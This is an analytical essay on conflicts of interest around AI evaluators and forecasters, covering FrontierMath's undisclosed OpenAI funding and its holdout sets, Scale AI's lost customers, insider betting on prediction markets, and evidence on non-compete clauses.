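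In January 2025 a contractor posted a complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, on the forum LessWrong. Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply and wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing its funder and OpenAI's access to the data. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch's official statement adds that the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are compatible if the contract protected only OpenAI's name and its access. Besiroglu also said that some mathematicians had heard that a laboratory was providing funding. So Epoch could have told all of them that much, and OpenAI's terms explain only part of Epoch's silence.

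Epoch kept its promise to OpenAI. The mathematicians had promised secrecy themselves, but apparently had nothing in writing about who would see their work.

One commenter asked why anyone minded, since OpenAI already had plenty of hard problems to train on. Another answered that good, difficult tests are much scarcer than training data, and that some contributors probably thought they were helping to warn the world about dangerous AI. A third thought the benefit of informing the public outweighed any acceleration of AI development, but still called the concealment a mistake.

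### A verbal promise about training

Besiroglu also said that Epoch and OpenAI had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Several readers told him to get it in writing. A contributing mathematician doubted that this would help, because they could not see how anyone would check compliance and because people often train on data without noticing. Another reader replied that breaking a written commitment would at least carry more legal risk if a whistleblower exposed it.

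The promise also didn't cover using the problems to choose between designs, which is valuable to a developer. Suppose OpenAI builds ten versions of a model and runs each on 250 problems. If every version can really solve 20% of them, the scores will still vary by luck, and the best will typically be about 24% (assuming that each version's luck is independent). If OpenAI picks that version, its score will be about four points too high, even though no model has trained on the problems. If the versions differ in ability, OpenAI learns which design works better, and its research speeds up. A developer that had to send each finished model to Epoch for testing could compare designs far less often.

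Nat McAleese of OpenAI said on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This assurance is broader than the one Besiroglu described, and it is plausible because OpenAI presented o3 only weeks after the benchmark came out. But it covers only those two models, and outsiders cannot verify it.

Epoch's other safeguard was a holdout set. Epoch's first account of it was misleading, because Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. According to The Decoder, he believed OpenAI's o3 score but said that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test. Epoch then said that the set would have 50 problems, and that OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions.

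The economist Paul Romer objected that this was no longer a test on problems OpenAI had never seen. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he accused the two organisations of going through the motions. He had a point, because a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them, or train on similar problems. Withholding the solutions makes this slower and more expensive, but doesn't prevent it.

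Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. OpenAI had run its tests without Epoch and may have used more computing power and a different set of problems, so the gap between the two results does not show that OpenAI cheated.

Epoch has since published exactly what OpenAI can see. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where Epoch withholds them |
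|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the first row as "no evidence of over-fitting". Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the other two rows and adds that neither gap is statistically significant.

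These results are reassuring about large-scale cheating, but they can't rule out a smaller breach. With only 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3, a gap of less than about 15 points could plausibly be due to chance. In Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. Those problems may be easier, which could hide some benefit from seeing the others.

Epoch could get around this by using a rival's model as a control. If a Google model also solved 25% of the shared Tier 4 problems and 55% of the withheld ones, GPT-5.4 Pro's scores would give no reason to suspect that OpenAI's access had helped it. That suspicion would be reasonable if the Google model solved 55% of the withheld problems but only 10% of the shared ones.

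For the newest models, it hardly matters how OpenAI used the problems it could see. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which now has 43 problems. To score that high, it must have solved nearly all of the withheld problems too, so its ability is real.

### What Epoch changed afterwards

Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. Anyone can check whether it keeps these promises. The benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch now withholds from OpenAI both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the original Tier 4 problems. This meets Romer's objection for Tier 4 but not for Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI still has every question.

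Epoch went further with its next mathematics benchmark, a set of problems that no human has solved. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement for these open problems, companies can pay to use the programs that check proposed solutions, and Epoch promises to grant access uniformly and never exclusively. If a solution passes, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem. Uniform access removes the favouritism people had complained about. But it may speed up AI more, because several developers can now buy a grader that previously only one would have had.

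Some people wanted Epoch to make binding promises about a computer-use benchmark it was also developing in January 2025. An Epoch employee guessed that the benchmark would stay private and under Epoch's control as far as was feasible, but stressed that this was not a public commitment. Unlike the FrontierMath mathematicians, contributors to this benchmark could at least decide whether a guess was good enough.

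### Why Scale AI's customers left

FrontierMath involved a vague promise that outsiders couldn't check. Scale AI lost business even though nobody had shown that it broke a promise. Scale supplied hand-labelled training data to developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company that orders such data has to explain what it wants, so its orders reveal which skills it is trying to improve.

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for a new unit working on superintelligence. Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year. Within days Google was planning to leave, according to five people quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). OpenAI's finance chief signalled that OpenAI would keep working with Scale,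 but Fortune (2025) then reported that OpenAI was phasing out the work.

The Meta deal does not explain all of this. *Google cuts ties with Scale AI amid Meta's major investment* (Sultanli, 2025) relays a report that OpenAI had pulled back months earlier. Still, Meta's rivals could reasonably worry that it would learn their plans, even without evidence that Scale had told it anything. To use invented figures, if a leak would cost Google $1 billion and changing suppliers would cost $50 million, a 5% chance of a leak would be enough to justify leaving. Google also had other suppliers, whereas a researcher who stops talking to Epoch can't easily find a similar organization.

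The case gives only limited support to people who became guarded with Epoch after Mechanize launched. Meta's stake in Scale gave it a continuing interest in the secrets of Scale's customers. Nobody has reported that Epoch owns any part of Mechanize, so the colleagues who stayed at Epoch gained nothing from Mechanize's success. Mechanize's customers are in a position closer to Google's in 2025, because their supplier's former chief executive now works for one of their competitors.

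### Investing on forecasts and betting on secrets

AI forecasters can also make money by investing. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a forecast of very fast AI progress, and then started an investment fund with the same name. By mid-2025 the fund reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion.

Aschenbrenner wrote that the essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. The first two raise no problem of trust, because anyone could have read the same data, concluded that developers would need enormous numbers of chips and power stations, and bought shares in the companies that supply them. The gossip is harder to judge. American law generally prohibits trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty, but it usually allows an analyst to combine public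 facts with minor private ones. Two people talking over lunch may not know which kind of information they have shared.

Outsiders can see part of what such a fund does, because large investment managers in the United States must report most of their listed shareholdings every quarter. The filings show what a manager bought but not why. To prove misuse, an investigator would need to show that the manager would not have bought the shares without a particular conversation, which is the same counterfactual problem that makes acceleration hard to prove.

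A simple ban avoids that problem. *Editorial standards and ethics*, the policy of the AI newsletter Transformer, bars staff from owning or betting on individual shares in companies they cover and from owning funds that specialise in AI, but allows broad index funds. An editor who finds a forbidden share in a reporter's account doesn't have to work out what the reporter knew when buying it. Forecasting groups and evaluators could adopt the same rule, although it would also have to cover private companies and prediction markets.

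Prediction markets let people bet on events such as the release date of a model. Early in 2026, OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential company information in connection with these markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired. OpenAI's policy forbids staff to use such information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. The company has not said who the employee was or what the trades were, so outsiders can't tell how serious the breach was or how OpenAI discovered it.

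Two cases outside AI development show how such rules can work. The prediction market Kalshi noticed a user who had bet about $4,000 on videos by the YouTuber MrBeast with "near-perfect" success, and found that he worked for MrBeast's company as an editor. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi suspended him for two years, fined him $20,000 and alerted regulators, and that his employer dismissed him. *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with insider trading in May, alleging that he used confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on bets about search trends.

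A platform can test repeated bets for suspicious patterns. A gambler who makes 20 independent bets at even odds will win them all about once in a million attempts, so someone who wins all 20 probably has inside information. A single bet on one release date gives an investigator almost no evidence. People who place one careful bet are therefore less likely to appear in the news, so the reported cases can't show how common insider betting is.

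The platforms also have mixed motives. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information because their bets make prices more informative. Forecasters who read those prices may benefit, but a company whose secret is revealed this way does not, and it will probably tell its staff and evaluators less in future.

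### What studies of non-compete clauses show

A ban on betting doesn't stop people from taking their knowledge to a new job. Employers have long tried to prevent this with non-compete clauses, which bar someone from joining or starting a rival for a set period. Economists can measure the effects of these clauses because American states have changed their laws on them at different times.

Michigan began to enforce non-compete clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, 2009) used patent records to follow inventors between employers and compared Michigan with other states that did not enforce the clauses. It found that enforcement made Michigan's inventors about 8% less likely to change employers. Patent records miss anyone who moves and never patents again,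 but the study is good evidence that the clauses discourage people from changing employers. Later work by Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh found that the change also encouraged inventors to leave Michigan for states without enforcement, so some knowledge left the state too.

Hawaii, by contrast, banned noncompete clauses for technology workers in 2015. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found in *Locked In?* that these workers then changed jobs about 11% more often, and that new hires' pay rose by about 4%. So the clauses restrict everyone who signs them, including the many who never planned to take anything to a rival.

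Noncompete clauses also hold back research. In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei compared changes in many states' laws and found that a typical move towards stricter enforcement reduced patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by 16 to 19% over ten years. The clauses would hold back safety research as well as the AI progress that some readers might want to slow.

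None of these studies covers AI evaluators or tracks what people told their new employers. They measure job moves, pay and patents, so readers have to infer how much knowledge people passed on. An 8% reduction in job moves is also small if the aim is to stop a few determined founders.

Unenforceable clauses may still affect what people do. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed about 11,500 American workers and found that those with non-competes were less likely to leave their jobs, even in states whose courts don't enforce these clauses, partly because they feared a lawsuit. An evaluator in California should not rely on this, because since 2024 it has been illegal there even to include most non-competes in a contract.

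### Outside experts who join AI developers

In 2026 several well-known outside experts went to work for AI developers. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left academic jobs for Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute, and the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin joined Google DeepMind. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, became OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Celia Ford listed these moves in the Transformer newsletter (Hashim 2026, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*) and compared them to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they oversee.

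Ford gave two reasons for the moves, pay and access. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical professor in these subjects, but she thought access might be even more tempting than money. Ball has argued that people need to go inside the companies to see the decisions that matter. If he is right, developers that told outsiders more would lose one of their advantages in recruiting them.

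These moves probably do little to speed up AI. An economist who studies wages doesn't give a developer better training tasks, and most of what a professor knows is already published. Ford worried mainly about independence, because people who join a company may avoid certain topics and experts who hope to join one may soften their criticism. She granted that academics also have bad incentives and that many AI company employees criticise their employers openly. Six prominent examples don't establish how common these moves are, and nobody seems to have counted how many experts developers have approached or how many have refused.

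People also move from AI developers to evaluators. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, helped to found the Forecasting Research Institute and now runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Someone with that background may understand a developer better than any outsider could, but may also have old loyalties or grudges. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This is a sensible test, but staff apply it to themselves, and they may never write down a hope of being hired by a developer one day.

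### Which duties other people can check

The sceptic was right about know-how, but many useful duties don't depend on controlling it.

| Duty | What someone could check | How far the check goes |
|---|---|---|
| Not to own or bet on AI companies | Brokerage and betting accounts | Good, unless the person uses a friend's account |
| Not to start or join a certain kind of business for a year | Company records and job announcements | Good, but often unenforceable in California |
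| To tell contributors who pays and who gets the data | The contract, or what contributors received | Good once somebody discloses the contract |
| Not to train on shared tasks | Scores on withheld tasks, with a rival's model as a control | Catches large breaches only |
| Not to use a test to choose between model designs | The developer's internal records | Depends on an embedded evaluator or a whistleblower |
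| Not to use general skill or remembered advice | Almost nothing | Rests on reputation |

Reputation works best as a safeguard when the people who might stop trusting a company or forecaster are also the ones paying them. Scale risked losing $200 million a year from Google as soon as Google became suspicious. Besiroglu had much less to lose from angering AI safety researchers. He apologised for FrontierMath in January 2025 and upset many of them again by founding Mechanize in April, but his investors, his customers and eventually Google wanted what he was selling. A researcher who relies on a forecaster's reputation should therefore ask whether the forecaster will still need her trust after leaving his job.
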